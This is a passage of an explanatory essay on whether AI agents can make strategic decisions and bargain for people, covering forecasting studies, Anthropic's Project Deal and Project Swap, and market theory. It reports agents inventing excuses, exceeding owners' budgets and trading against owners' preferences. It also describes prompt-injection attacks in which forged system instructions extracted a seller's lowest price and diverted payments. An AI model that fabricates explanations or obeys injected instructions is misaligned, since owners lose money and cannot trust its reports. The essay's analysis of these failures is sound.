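Most educated people in 1633 would have done the same, though, so the example shows Galileo's rarity as much as a model's limits. In the debate, Csaszar replies that humans also learn only from past experience, and Lakhani adds that the Wright brothers built on 30 years of other people's aviation research. Felin cites a real version of the 1633 experiment, called Ranke-4B, in which researchers trained models only on text from before dates such as 1913. He reports that these models repeat the dominant beliefs of their time. But the name suggests a tiny model, with about four billion parameters, so its failure is weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

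AI systems now design proteins and come up with new scientific hypotheses, as Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) point out in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*. Felin and Holweg's claim that a language model cannot generate new knowledge or solve new problems is therefore no longer true, but a narrower version of their argument still holds. A laboratory can test a new protein fairly quickly, whereas the founder of a new kind of business often has to launch it to learn whether the theory behind it was right.

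Csaszar and colleagues also tested whether models can judge new ventures. In the autumn of 2025 they used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so the results did not exist yet. Each model read anonymous summaries of about 500 words and predicted, for every pair of projects, which would raise more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 79% of the pairs correctly. The best of three investors with MBA training got 67%, and a ranking pooled from 346 managers got 56%, hardly better than guessing.

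Gemini's lead over the managers is too large to attribute to chance. Its lead over the best investor is less certain (*p* = 0.063), and three investors, all current students or recent graduates, are a limited sample of human expertise. Anthropic's models ranked near the bottom. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't make useful predictions about the future. The test covers only predictions of what a crowd will pay for within a few weeks. The models didn't have to think of a product, and the test counts a venture as a failure even if the crowd was wrong to ignore it.

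Felin cares most about such ventures, and cites a 2025 study by Bonelli of venture capitalists who adopted machine-learning tools. These investors became better at picking companies that resembled past successes, but less likely to back the unusual ones that occasionally become enormous. This is the best evidence for Felin's side because it concerns real investments, but the tools were predictive analytics rather than agents that can investigate a company. Felin also cites Gius's finding that start-ups do best when judges disagree about them. That is a good reason to distrust averages, but it is also a pattern in past data, and an investor could easily program a computer to look for disagreement.

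### Decisions with slow feedback

A manager who sets prices finds out within days whether they were too high, but one who buys a competitor may not know for ten years whether the purchase was a good one, and by then the economy has changed as well. If a decision-maker is right 60% of the time, it takes about 200 decisions to have a good chance of telling their record from coin-flipping. An agent that sets 200 prices a week could have enough decisions after one week if the results were independent, while a chief executive who makes two acquisitions a year would need 100 years.

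Current AI systems have improved fastest where a computer can check the answer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in November that they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers written by leading agents. Business strategy is a different subject, but it is similarly open-ended, and developers have few clear right answers for training models on it.

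The journal that published the debate introduced it with an essay, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, on when a firm can sensibly let an AI decide. Someone must be able to score the AI's decisions often and credibly, and the firm must be able to contain or reverse the AI's mistakes, define a good result and assign responsibility. The essay predicts that AI will first take over the strategic decisions where its performance is easiest to measure, even if those decisions require a lot of thought.

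Slow feedback is a problem for people too. A chief executive who has made six acquisitions may be more confident than one making her first, but she has little more evidence to go on. A computer program has one advantage here because it can learn from many firms' deals, and an event that is rare for a single firm may be common in the whole economy. The essay describes a study by Kumar and colleagues in which machine-learning models trained on a long history of acquisitions outperformed human decision-makers at predicting how the stock market would react to them. The market's reaction is only a substitute for success, since investors can welcome a deal that loses money for a decade, but a board that relies on its chief executive's experience has no better measure.

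### Rules against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas, on questions such as whether a student would succeed or a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did about as well as the experts or better in all but one study. Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies in 2000. The formulas were clearly more accurate in between a third and almost half, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts in at most 16%.

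People, unlike formulas, can give different answers to the same facts. Csaszar and colleagues cite Meehl's book to argue that removing this inconsistency can improve predictions a good deal. In the debate, Felin cites the same book to make nearly the opposite point, that a pattern across a population may explain little about a single case. In Meehl's example, a formula might predict that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday because he does most weeks, but somebody who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

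Managers often think they know something about an applicant that a test has missed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and after its introduction new employees stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still hire a yellow applicant ahead of a green one. Those who made more of these exceptions ended up with recruits who left sooner, which suggests that the exceptions weren't based on useful information the test had missed.

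Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied a higher-stakes decision, in which New York City judges choose whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. They trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so they started with the people whom lenient judges had released and used the algorithm to choose which of them to jail, until it was as strict as the stricter judges. They estimated that the algorithm could cut failures to appear and new crimes by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without an increase in crime.

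Both studies involve thousands of similar cases, results that arrive within months, and an outcome that somebody had already chosen. New York law, for example, told judges to consider the risk of flight. An employer who cared more about kindness to customers than about length of service might be right to overrule the hiring test. Similarly, a judge who seems to predict badly may be pursuing a goal that the data do not record, so Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether this could explain their results. The research is therefore strong evidence against trusting experience in repeated decisions, but it is much less relevant to choosing goals.

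### Forecasting tournaments

Meehl's formulas needed many similar cases, but a language model can attempt a question nobody has asked before. On the forecasting site Metaculus, bots compete with professional forecasters on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question over the summer, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

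The tie does not prove that the two teams are equally good. The *p*-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either team could be moderately better. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. Not every bot is this good, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points. Still, another tournament also points towards parity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, compares models with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

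These results bear most directly on Knight's view that unusual situations leave people with little except opinion. The bots' opinions about such situations are now about as accurate as those of very good human forecasters. But somebody else wrote the questions the bots answered, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. The head of a rival carmaker has to notice that Tesla matters before thinking to ask that.

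### Splitting a decision

The two bodies of evidence mostly cover different decisions, so they conflict less than the people who cite them.

| Decision | When the result arrives | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring for similar jobs, granting bail | Months | Large studies in which statistical rules beat people |
| Forecasting an event with a date | Weeks to months | Tournaments in which the best bots roughly match professionals |
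| Ranking new products by early demand | Weeks | One small test, in which the best models beat managers |
| Backing an unusual venture | Years | A study in which investors with predictive tools missed rare successes |
| Inventing a new kind of business | Years | Historical examples and theory, with few direct tests |
| Choosing goals and bearable losses | No result settles it | Theory, since there is no correct answer to score |

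Large decisions usually combine several of these rows. Suppose a firm's owner could save £3 million a year by closing a factory with 200 workers. An agent may well be better than her at forecasting the savings, the reaction of customers and the workers' chances of finding other jobs. It can also calculate that keeping the factory open costs £15,000 a year for each job. But whether a job in that town is worth £15,000 a year to her depends on her values, which the agent can't learn from records of past factory closures.

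## How do agents fare when they bargain for people?

An agent that bargains for someone also has to know what she values, even in a deal as small as the sale of a used bicycle. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators for supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Since early 2025, several experiments have studied agent-to-agent bargaining, in which an AI agent represents each side. They measured who gains, who loses, and how well the agents follow instructions.

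### A market in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees who volunteered in the company's San Francisco office. Each volunteer received a $100 budget and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted offers on Slack, haggled and closed deals. Nobody approved individual purchases, so this was full delegation. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the volunteers later met to exchange the goods. In a survey, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

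Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, including the one whose deals counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Among items that sold in at least two of the markets, Opus agents earned sellers $2.68 more per item on average and saved buyers $2.45.

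On these estimates, an item costs about $5 more when the seller has Opus and the buyer has Haiku than when the models are swapped, a difference equal to a quarter of the $20 average price. If both sides have Opus, the price is only 23 cents higher than if both have Haiku, so the benefit comes from having a better model than the other side. Anthropic warns that the estimates may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

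Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. The average participant took part in about five, so Haiku users may well have lost more from the missed deals than from the worse prices.

Anthropic concludes that the people with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. But deals that are unfair in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Participants also ranked what they had bought and sold in each market. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result. With only 28 people, a real preference of that size would go undetected about four times in five, so some people may have noticed.

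Owners outside an experiment are less likely to notice that their agent got a worse deal, because they see only one result. The seller of the bike would know that she got $38, but not that another agent could have got $65.

The volunteers were also an unusual group. They work for Anthropic, which makes the agents, and they were trading with colleagues using money the company gave them. A market of strangers would probably include more people who try to cheat.

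### What a short interview leaves out

One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had inferred his taste correctly but didn't know what he owned, which few people would think to mention in an interview. Agents also made things up to fill gaps in what they knew. While two agents were arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one apologised for a delay and blamed it on moving house.

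Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), the sequel, measured how much an agent learns from a short conversation. In September, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for five minutes about what they like to read. They also ranked ten books so Anthropic could compare their rankings with their agents'. The typical agent agreed with its owner on 61% of pairs. That is about 27 of the 45 possible pairs, only four or five more than random guessing would get. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, and it may be.

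The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. A better model alone can't fix this. An agent with access to its owner's bookshelves or purchase history would presumably do better, but the owner would have to give up some privacy.

The more cooperative agents also knowingly accepted books their owners liked less so that everyone would get one, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. Some owners would have approved of this and others wouldn't, and an agent that has talked to its owner for five minutes can't easily tell which. The report adds that Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers serve a client while reaching a fair result. The company is also considering how often an agent should check with its user, and has explored a signed document that sets out the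 agent's task and rules.

### When the other side has a better model

An earlier experiment found similar price gaps with much weaker models. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models haggle over real electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale price, and the buyer's agent had a budget. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the stronger models of the time. Compared with the prices reached when R1 acted for both sides, weaker models paid 1% to 2% more when buying from it and accepted 7% to 14% less when selling to it.

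The 14% is the drop in the sale price, although Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes it as lost profit. Profit falls by a much larger percentage. If a shop pays $80 for a product and normally sells it for $100, a price 14% lower cuts its profit from $20 to $6. The average sale in this comparison was over $1.4 million, so the percentages mostly reflect expensive property and may not apply to cheaper products such as headphones.

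Some of these agents also ignored their instructions. The smaller of two Qwen models exceeded its budget in nearly 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for R1. In Stanford HAI's example, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that cost $1,000, and the agent agreed to pay $900.

A generous budget caused a different problem. Many buyers' agents told sellers' agents how much they could spend when asked, and some then paid more than the retail price. Even without such mistakes, agents bargained less hard when they had more money, and the average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. An owner should therefore be careful about telling her agent the most she would pay. If she sets a spending cap in the account itself, the agent shouldn't know the figure.

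Those models are all out of date now, and an experiment with newer ones suggests that the crudest mistakes have become rare. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between a supplier and a shop, which had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the shop knew whether demand was high or low. In tests where both sides used the same model, the weakest of the nine models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, all top models in late 2025, never did. However, the instructions gave the agents every formula they needed to check a contract, and a real owner may not be able to provide those.

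Liang and Xu also found that the better model wins among OpenAI's models, but not reliably between companies. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer kept 37.9% of the joint gain, and the smaller GPT-5 mini kept 35.2%. Qwen3-Max was good at finding deals that benefited both sides, but it kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the other companies' best models. Gemini 3 Pro took 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller.

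Project Deal compared only two models from one company, so it could not have shown this. Paying for a vendor's better model is probably worthwhile if the deals are large enough. An owner choosing between vendors should test each model in the role she needs it for, since a model that buys well may sell poorly.

### Tough, friendly or patient

Some participants in Project Deal told their agents to bargain hard, but it didn't seem to help. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that was because they had asked for higher prices in the interview. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.778). However, that *p*-value implies a margin of error of nearly $4 in either direction, which is more than the $2.45 that Opus saved buyers. The experiment could therefore have missed a large benefit or harm from tough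 instructions.

Project Swap is better evidence, because Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again mattered more than the instructions, though 凤凰网 reports that agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better than others.

In February 2025, researchers at MIT held a much larger contest, inviting people to write instructions for negotiating agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports that 278 people from more than 40 countries took part and that their agents negotiated 180,098 times. In the final round, the agents bargained over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. A language model scored each set of instructions for warmth and for dominance.

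Warm agents earned more overall because they reached agreement more often. In negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more than submissive ones. An agent's average earnings per negotiation equal the share of its negotiations that end in a deal multiplied by its average earnings per deal. For example, a tough agent that closes 60% of its negotiations at £100 each averages £60, while a friendly one that closes 90% at £80 averages £72.

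One contestant described by MIT Sloan, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics, and other agents routinely walked away from it. Another, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport first, then use what it had learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It did well on nearly every measure. But participants chose their own instructions, so those who favoured warmth may have written better ones. Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has poor alternatives and will keep negotiating however badly the other treats it.

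Another contestant, "Inject+Voss", did well by cheating. It sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction and told them to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one. The message promised that the answers "will not be visible to me". Sellers' agents sometimes complied, revealing their lowest price. This technique, called prompt injection, exploits agents' confusion about whose orders to follow, as the forged board minutes did in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom.

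The most powerful instruction in Liang and Xu's experiment had nothing to do with tone. They told each agent how patient to be, with a number *δ* between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a deal in the next round is worth 90% of the same deal now. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out how two perfectly rational bargainers who take turns would split a gain. The one who makes the first offer gets

(1 − *δ*₂) / (1 − *δ*₁*δ*₂),

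where *δ*₁ is that bargainer's patience and *δ*₂ the other's. If both are at 0.9, the first gets 53%. If the first is at 0.4, the share falls to 16%, because the other side can afford to wait.

The patience settings explained 90% of the variation in how agents split the gain, leaving aside differences between vendors. That figure is partly due to the wide range of settings Liang and Xu chose. But agents exchange offers in seconds, so an owner can tell hers to be much more patient than she is. This may work less well outside the experiment, where the other side doesn't automatically know how patient her agent is, and where the other owner can do the same.

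### Choosing among many sellers

Most shopping involves finding the right seller as well as agreeing on a price. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a project led by Microsoft, simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, questions their agents, receives proposals and pays for one. The customer's benefit is

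*U* = *VF* − *P*,

where *P* is the price and *V*, the value of getting what she wants, is twice what the items usually cost. *F* is 1 if the order meets all her requirements and 0 if it misses any. Suppose a customer wants a meal that usually costs $20, at a restaurant with parking. If her agent finds one for $18, she gains $22. If the restaurant has no parking, she loses $18.

When the search tool showed agents only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search, and a longer list of results lowered performance further. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues had set GPT-5 to do very little reasoning, however. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however long the list was.

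The agents also accepted the first proposal they received in at least 60% of cases, and in some tests GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time. The competing businesses in these tests seem to have been identical, so the customers probably lost nothing by this. But if real shopping agents behaved this way, a restaurant would gain more from answering quickly than from cutting its prices.

Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses lie about awards, invent reviews or hide instructions in their descriptions. Hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send all of their payments to the dishonest business, while Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation. Every model in these tests dates from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may well compare offers before they pay. Differences in how well agents resist fraud could still matter more to customers than differences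 in how well they haggle, because a customer who pays a fake restaurant loses the whole price of the meal.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

An owner can use an AI for advice and make the offers herself, instead of handing over the whole negotiation. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements in an experiment with 243 people, who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each chip colour was worth a different amount to each player, and nobody knew the others' values. On each turn, one player proposed a swap and the other two privately accepted or declined.

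Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The adviser suggested a move, which the player could change. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't stop it. Players could also take any turn without the AI. When asked what they would choose for another game, 44% of players picked the adviser, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% no AI.

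Groups did best when they had access to the delegate. Groups without AI achieved 54% of the greatest possible joint gain. Access to the delegate added about eight percentage points, access to the coach three, and access to the adviser less than one.

An invented example shows where the extra gain comes from. A red chip is worth 10 cents to Ann and 40 cents to Ben, and a green one is worth 50 cents to Ann and 30 cents to Ben. If Ann gives Ben three red chips for three green ones, she gains $1.20 and he gains 30 cents, for a total of $1.50. If she gives him seven red for three green, she gains 80 cents and he gains $1.90, for a total of $2.70. People tend to propose small, equal swaps like the first one, which look fair but miss much of the possible gain. The AI proposed larger trades. Players with an adviser changed 29% of its proposals, and made them smaller more often than larger. Only about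 30% of players with a coach changed an offer after getting its comments.

The evidence that the delegate helped is suggestive at best. Its effect on groups was statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.033), but not after a correction for testing three kinds of help (*p* = 0.10). Groups with access to a delegate also did slightly better than simulated groups made up entirely of agents, which achieved 60% of the possible gain. That would be surprising if the agents were the only source of the improvement, since people still made about half of the offers. The comparison group came from an earlier experiment with the same game, and chance differences between the two experiments may have inflated the result.

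Human caution doesn't fully explain the delegate's lead either. Accepted offers from the AI were about equally common in adviser and delegate games and created similar gains. The offers people made without help differed more, creating more joint gain in the delegate games. Perhaps players copied the agents' bolder trades, or perhaps the players who refused to delegate were better. The adviser was also at a disadvantage because the model took about ten seconds to respond and players had only 60 seconds per turn.

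In *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also tested agents that calculate their offers with probability theory instead of a language model. These agents earned the most, even though other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. This strategy worked because rejection had few lasting consequences in the game, where players were anonymous and had no relationship to protect. In Project Deal, by contrast, one volunteer asked for a gentle agent because the buyers would be coworkers and it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler".

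## Does a market still work when agents bargain on both sides?

A manager who needs a report usually asks an employee to write it, without negotiating a price. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why companies work this way if markets coordinate people so well. He answered that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find out prices, then negotiate and sign a separate contract for each deal. Economists call these transaction costs. A firm avoids many of them with a single contract, in which an employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

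### Cheaper deals and the size of firms

*The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), points out that transaction costs consist largely of work agents could do very cheaply, such as comparing prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. An agent could start negotiating with many landlords at once for a holiday rental more than a year ahead. Firms could also bargain with suppliers that are too small to be worth a buyer's time today. But Liang and Xu note that an agent's systematic errors would then affect all of those deals.

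Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, extends the idea to bargains that nobody strikes now because they would mean negotiating with many people over small sums. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, a family with an asthmatic child has an agent that charges diesel trucks for using their street. A truck's agent either pays the residents or chooses another route. Suppose a detour would cost £3, and 39 other households would each accept 5p to let the truck pass. If the family also accepts 5p, the truck's agent pays £2 in total and the truck drives through. If the family wants £2, the total is £3.95 and the truck goes around.

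Krier accepts that such bargains depend on a state. Courts have to enforce the payments, and somebody must first decide whether residents have a right to clean air or trucks have a right to use the road. That decision determines who pays whom. It can also change the outcome, because a poor household that needs money may sell its right to clean air cheaply.

Firms might shrink if markets become cheaper to use. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts this for fields in which knowledge changes quickly, with work moving from large companies to small, specialised agents. But agents can also make a company cheaper to run. Coase saw the same two effects in the telephone, which made it easier to manage a distant branch and to deal with a distant supplier. He concluded that the effect on firms depends on whether the cost of running a company or the cost of using the market falls more.

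For example, a furniture maker spends £50,000 a year managing its own drivers. Finding and supervising outside hauliers would cost £60,000, so it keeps the drivers. If agents cut the cost of finding and supervising hauliers to £30,000 and the cost of managing drivers to £40,000, the firm should switch to hauliers. If the cost of managing drivers falls to £20,000 instead, the firm should keep its drivers.

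Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give reasons to expect larger firms. Agents can pass information to each other almost instantly, and a company can copy what one agent has learned to all the others. They cite a model in which falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few giants. These are all theoretical predictions, and the trials so far don't favour either side. The runaway offsite planning at Ratliff's startup suggests that coordination inside a company of agents still takes resources.

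### The objection from price discovery

The most serious objection to agent markets is that they might lower the cost of making deals while removing much of what makes the deals useful. It starts from Hayek's argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, and that prices let them act on it without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and manufacturers use less of it, though most never learn why.

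*When AI Agents Trade with AI Agents, Price Discovery Dies*, an April 2026 essay in Mises Wire, which is published by an institute that promotes free markets, turns this into a case against agents. It argues that trading also creates knowledge. A shopper who pays $12 rather than walk to a cheaper shop reveals something about her preferences that nobody could have learned beforehand. Neither the entrepreneur who launches a new product nor the customers know what it is worth until people decide whether to buy it. Two agents with fixed instructions, by contrast, can only calculate a price that those instructions already implied. If people learn what they want by choosing, and agents do all the choosing, then prices will reflect what people once told their agents and gradually become less informative.

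Prices can still carry information when agents follow fixed instructions. Suppose five factories each need one crate of tin and have told their agents to pay at most $100, $90, $80, $70 and $60. With four crates for sale, a price between $60 and $70 sells all of them. If a mine closes and only two crates are left, the price must rise to between $80 and $90. The two factories that value tin most still get it, although no factory has changed its instructions or heard about the mine. Hayek described this process. Each factory's limit is private, so nobody could have calculated the price in advance. Mises Wire's comparison of agent bargaining to a game in which everyone has complete information therefore doesn't fit this example.

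Theory supports the idea that a market can still work when agents bargain on both sides. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both name prices, as they do on a stock exchange. *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) analyses one in which traders always bid exactly what a good is worth to them, given what they already own. It proves that no worthwhile trades remain exactly when the market is in what economists call competitive equilibrium.

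Language models are less dependable than the traders in that theory. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), agents with private information traded in a prediction market, and the market became less efficient as the setting grew more complex, because the agents struggled to reason about each other. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), from November, compared auctions where agents had full information with auctions where they had only coarse information. With full information, sellers' agents set higher markups, whichever model they ran on. In markets with wide profit margins, nine of the models completed fewer trades as a result. Better models may fix these problems, but for now an owner can't assume that a market of agents will find the right price.

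Mises Wire also calls an agent economy "closer to central planning" than to a market, because people set their agents' goals much as planners set production targets. But Hayek defined central planning as the direction of an entire economy by one plan, and competition as planning by many separate people. By those definitions, an economy in which millions of owners instruct their own agents is much closer to competition. The comparison with central planning would be fairer if one company's model filled the gaps in everybody's instructions, because the same guesses would then influence everyone's purchases.

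### Can owners keep their agents up to date?

Owners can also change their minds. Someone whose agent buys the wrong coffee can return it and tell the agent why. An agent may also discover preferences its owner has never put into words. Shahidi and colleagues imagine a house-hunting agent that notices a buyer keeps favouring homes with large windows near parks, and asks whether daylight and green space matter to her. Human shoppers don't rethink every purchase either, and many buy the same coffee for years.

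Still, an owner who reviews her agent's purchases once a month reconsiders them less often than one who shops every week. An agent told to reorder coffee may never buy a new drink, so the maker of that drink won't find out whether she would have liked it. The economics site Knowledge Problem therefore expects the difficulty to shift from making trades to stating and learning preferences. This was already the main difficulty for the book-trading agents in Project Swap.

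Hadfield and Koh offer a more precise version of the objection. The danger to prices comes mainly from mistakes that many agents make in the same direction, as it does with investors who share a model. If most shopping agents overrate products with long descriptions, demand for those products rises even though customers like them no better, and manufacturers expand the factories that make them. Researchers could test for this by comparing what agents buy with what customers keep and buy again.

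The Mises Wire essay's main evidence comes from online advertising, where software has bought and sold advertising space for over a decade and fraudsters use bots to imitate human viewers. The essay puts fraud at 20% to 30% of spending in a trillion-dollar market, which is inconsistent with the losses of $41.4 billion it also cites, about 4% of that market. Fraud is common in advertising partly because buyers can't easily tell whether a human saw an advertisement, whereas most people who order coffee notice if it doesn't arrive. Similar fraud is therefore most likely in agent markets where owners can't check what their agents bought.

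### Paying for a stronger agent

Even if prices remain informative, spending on agents can use up some of the gains from trade. Suppose a buyer values a good at 100 and a seller values it at 60, so a sale creates a gain of 40. With equally good agents, they split it evenly. Either can pay 5 for a stronger agent, which wins 30 of the 40 against a basic one. If both pay, they split the gain evenly again, but each has spent 5. The table shows what each is left with, buyer first.

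| | Seller has the basic agent | Seller pays for the stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer has the basic agent | 20 and 20 | 10 and 25 |
| Buyer pays for the stronger agent | 25 and 10 | 15 and 15 |

The buyer is 5 better off if she pays, whatever the seller does, and the same is true for the seller. So both pay, and they keep 30 between them instead of 40. Neither gains by stopping alone, because whoever stops drops from 15 to 10. More generally, an upgrade is worth buying whenever it wins more from the other side than it costs. In Project Deal, the stronger model was worth roughly $2.50 an item against the weaker one, so a trader would want it at any price below $2.50 an item.

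The two owners could agree to use basic agents, but neither can easily check which model the other is running. The race may slow down by itself, since Shahidi and colleagues expect each increase in computing power to improve an agent's results by less than the last. Stronger agents can also increase the total gain. If they discover that the seller can save 15 by delivering a week later, and the buyer doesn't mind, the gain grows to 55. After paying for both agents, the owners keep 45, more than they had with the basic ones. For the owners, only the skill used to divide the gain is wasted, and part of what they pay is profit for the companies that sell the agents.

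Hadfield and Koh describe another race, in which owners choose how stubborn their agents are. A buyer whose agent insists on at least 25 of the 40 does well if the seller's agent accepts the remaining 15. If the seller gives his agent the same instruction, the two agents demand 50 between them and reach no deal. People have long hired tough negotiators for this reason, but an owner can adjust an agent's stubbornness much more precisely than a lawyer's.

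### Why bargainers hide what they would pay

In the example, both sides know there are 40 to share. Usually the buyer knows only her own value and the seller only his, and each has a reason to misstate it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no way of bargaining can fully solve this problem.

Under one simple rule, both agents name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. Suppose each side's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the buyer's is 80. If the seller asks for exactly what the item is worth to him and the buyer bids 80, her average gain is 16. If she bids 53 instead, it rises to about 21. She makes fewer deals, but she pays less in the ones she makes, and the ones she loses would have earned her little. The seller has the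 same reason to ask for more than his true value.

When both sides bluff as well as they can, a seller with value *s* and a buyer with value *b* name these prices:

ask = ⅔*s* + 25

bid = ⅔*b* + 8⅓

A seller who values an item at 60 asks for 65. A buyer who values it at 100 bids 75, and they trade at 70. But a buyer who values it at 80 bids only 61.7, so they don't trade and miss a possible gain of 20. Under this rule, people trade only when the buyer's value is at least 25 above the seller's. That excludes 44% of the trades that would benefit both sides, but these are the least valuable ones and account for only 16% of the total gain.

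Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rule captures more of the gain in this example. More generally, they showed that some worthwhile trades will fail whenever the two sides' possible values are spread over overlapping ranges, both sides can refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money.

More intelligent agents can't solve this problem, because the proof already assumes perfectly rational bargainers. Honest agents can't solve it either, because the buyer who values the item at 80 can tell her agent that her limit is 61.7, and the agent will report that in good faith. Even if the agents could read each other's instructions, they would learn only what the owners had chosen to write.

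*Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists several studies showing that the loss shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows, because a seller who exaggerates loses the customer to a competitor. Agents could therefore make ordinary shopping more efficient by contacting many sellers, but they can do much less for the sale of an unusual company or a dispute between two neighbours.

This is a problem for Krier, whose bargains often involve one developer and one street. Krier proposes that homeowners privately enter the lowest payment they would accept for a new building, and that everyone receives the same price, so that nobody gains by exaggerating. But if every homeowner must agree, the price has to satisfy whoever asks for the most, and that person does gain by exaggerating. Krier also suggests taxing homeowners on the price they name. This would discourage exaggeration, but homeowners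 couldn't opt out of the tax, so the bargain would no longer be entirely voluntary.

### Too many offers

Contacting more people also takes up their time. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, which AI can now write and adapt to each employer for almost nothing. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work at 50 firms. If an application takes an evening, each person might apply to five firms, so each firm receives about 100 applications. If agents apply everywhere, each firm receives 1,000. At five minutes per application, each firm's reading time rises from about eight hours to 83, while the number of jobs stays the same. Each applicant still has a reason to apply everywhere, because others do.

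An employer's agent could do the reading, but it would still have to choose among ten times as many candidates, most of whom may have little interest in the job. Employers could charge applicants for the time it takes to read each application. At £20 an hour, five minutes of reading costs £1.67, and a fee of that size would make an agent send only applications worth more than that to its owner. Websites have a similar problem with automated visits, and the internet company Cloudflare has introduced a way for them to charge agents for access. A fee for job applications would be hardest on unemployed people, so employers might do better to limit how many applications each person can send.

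### Who owns the agent?

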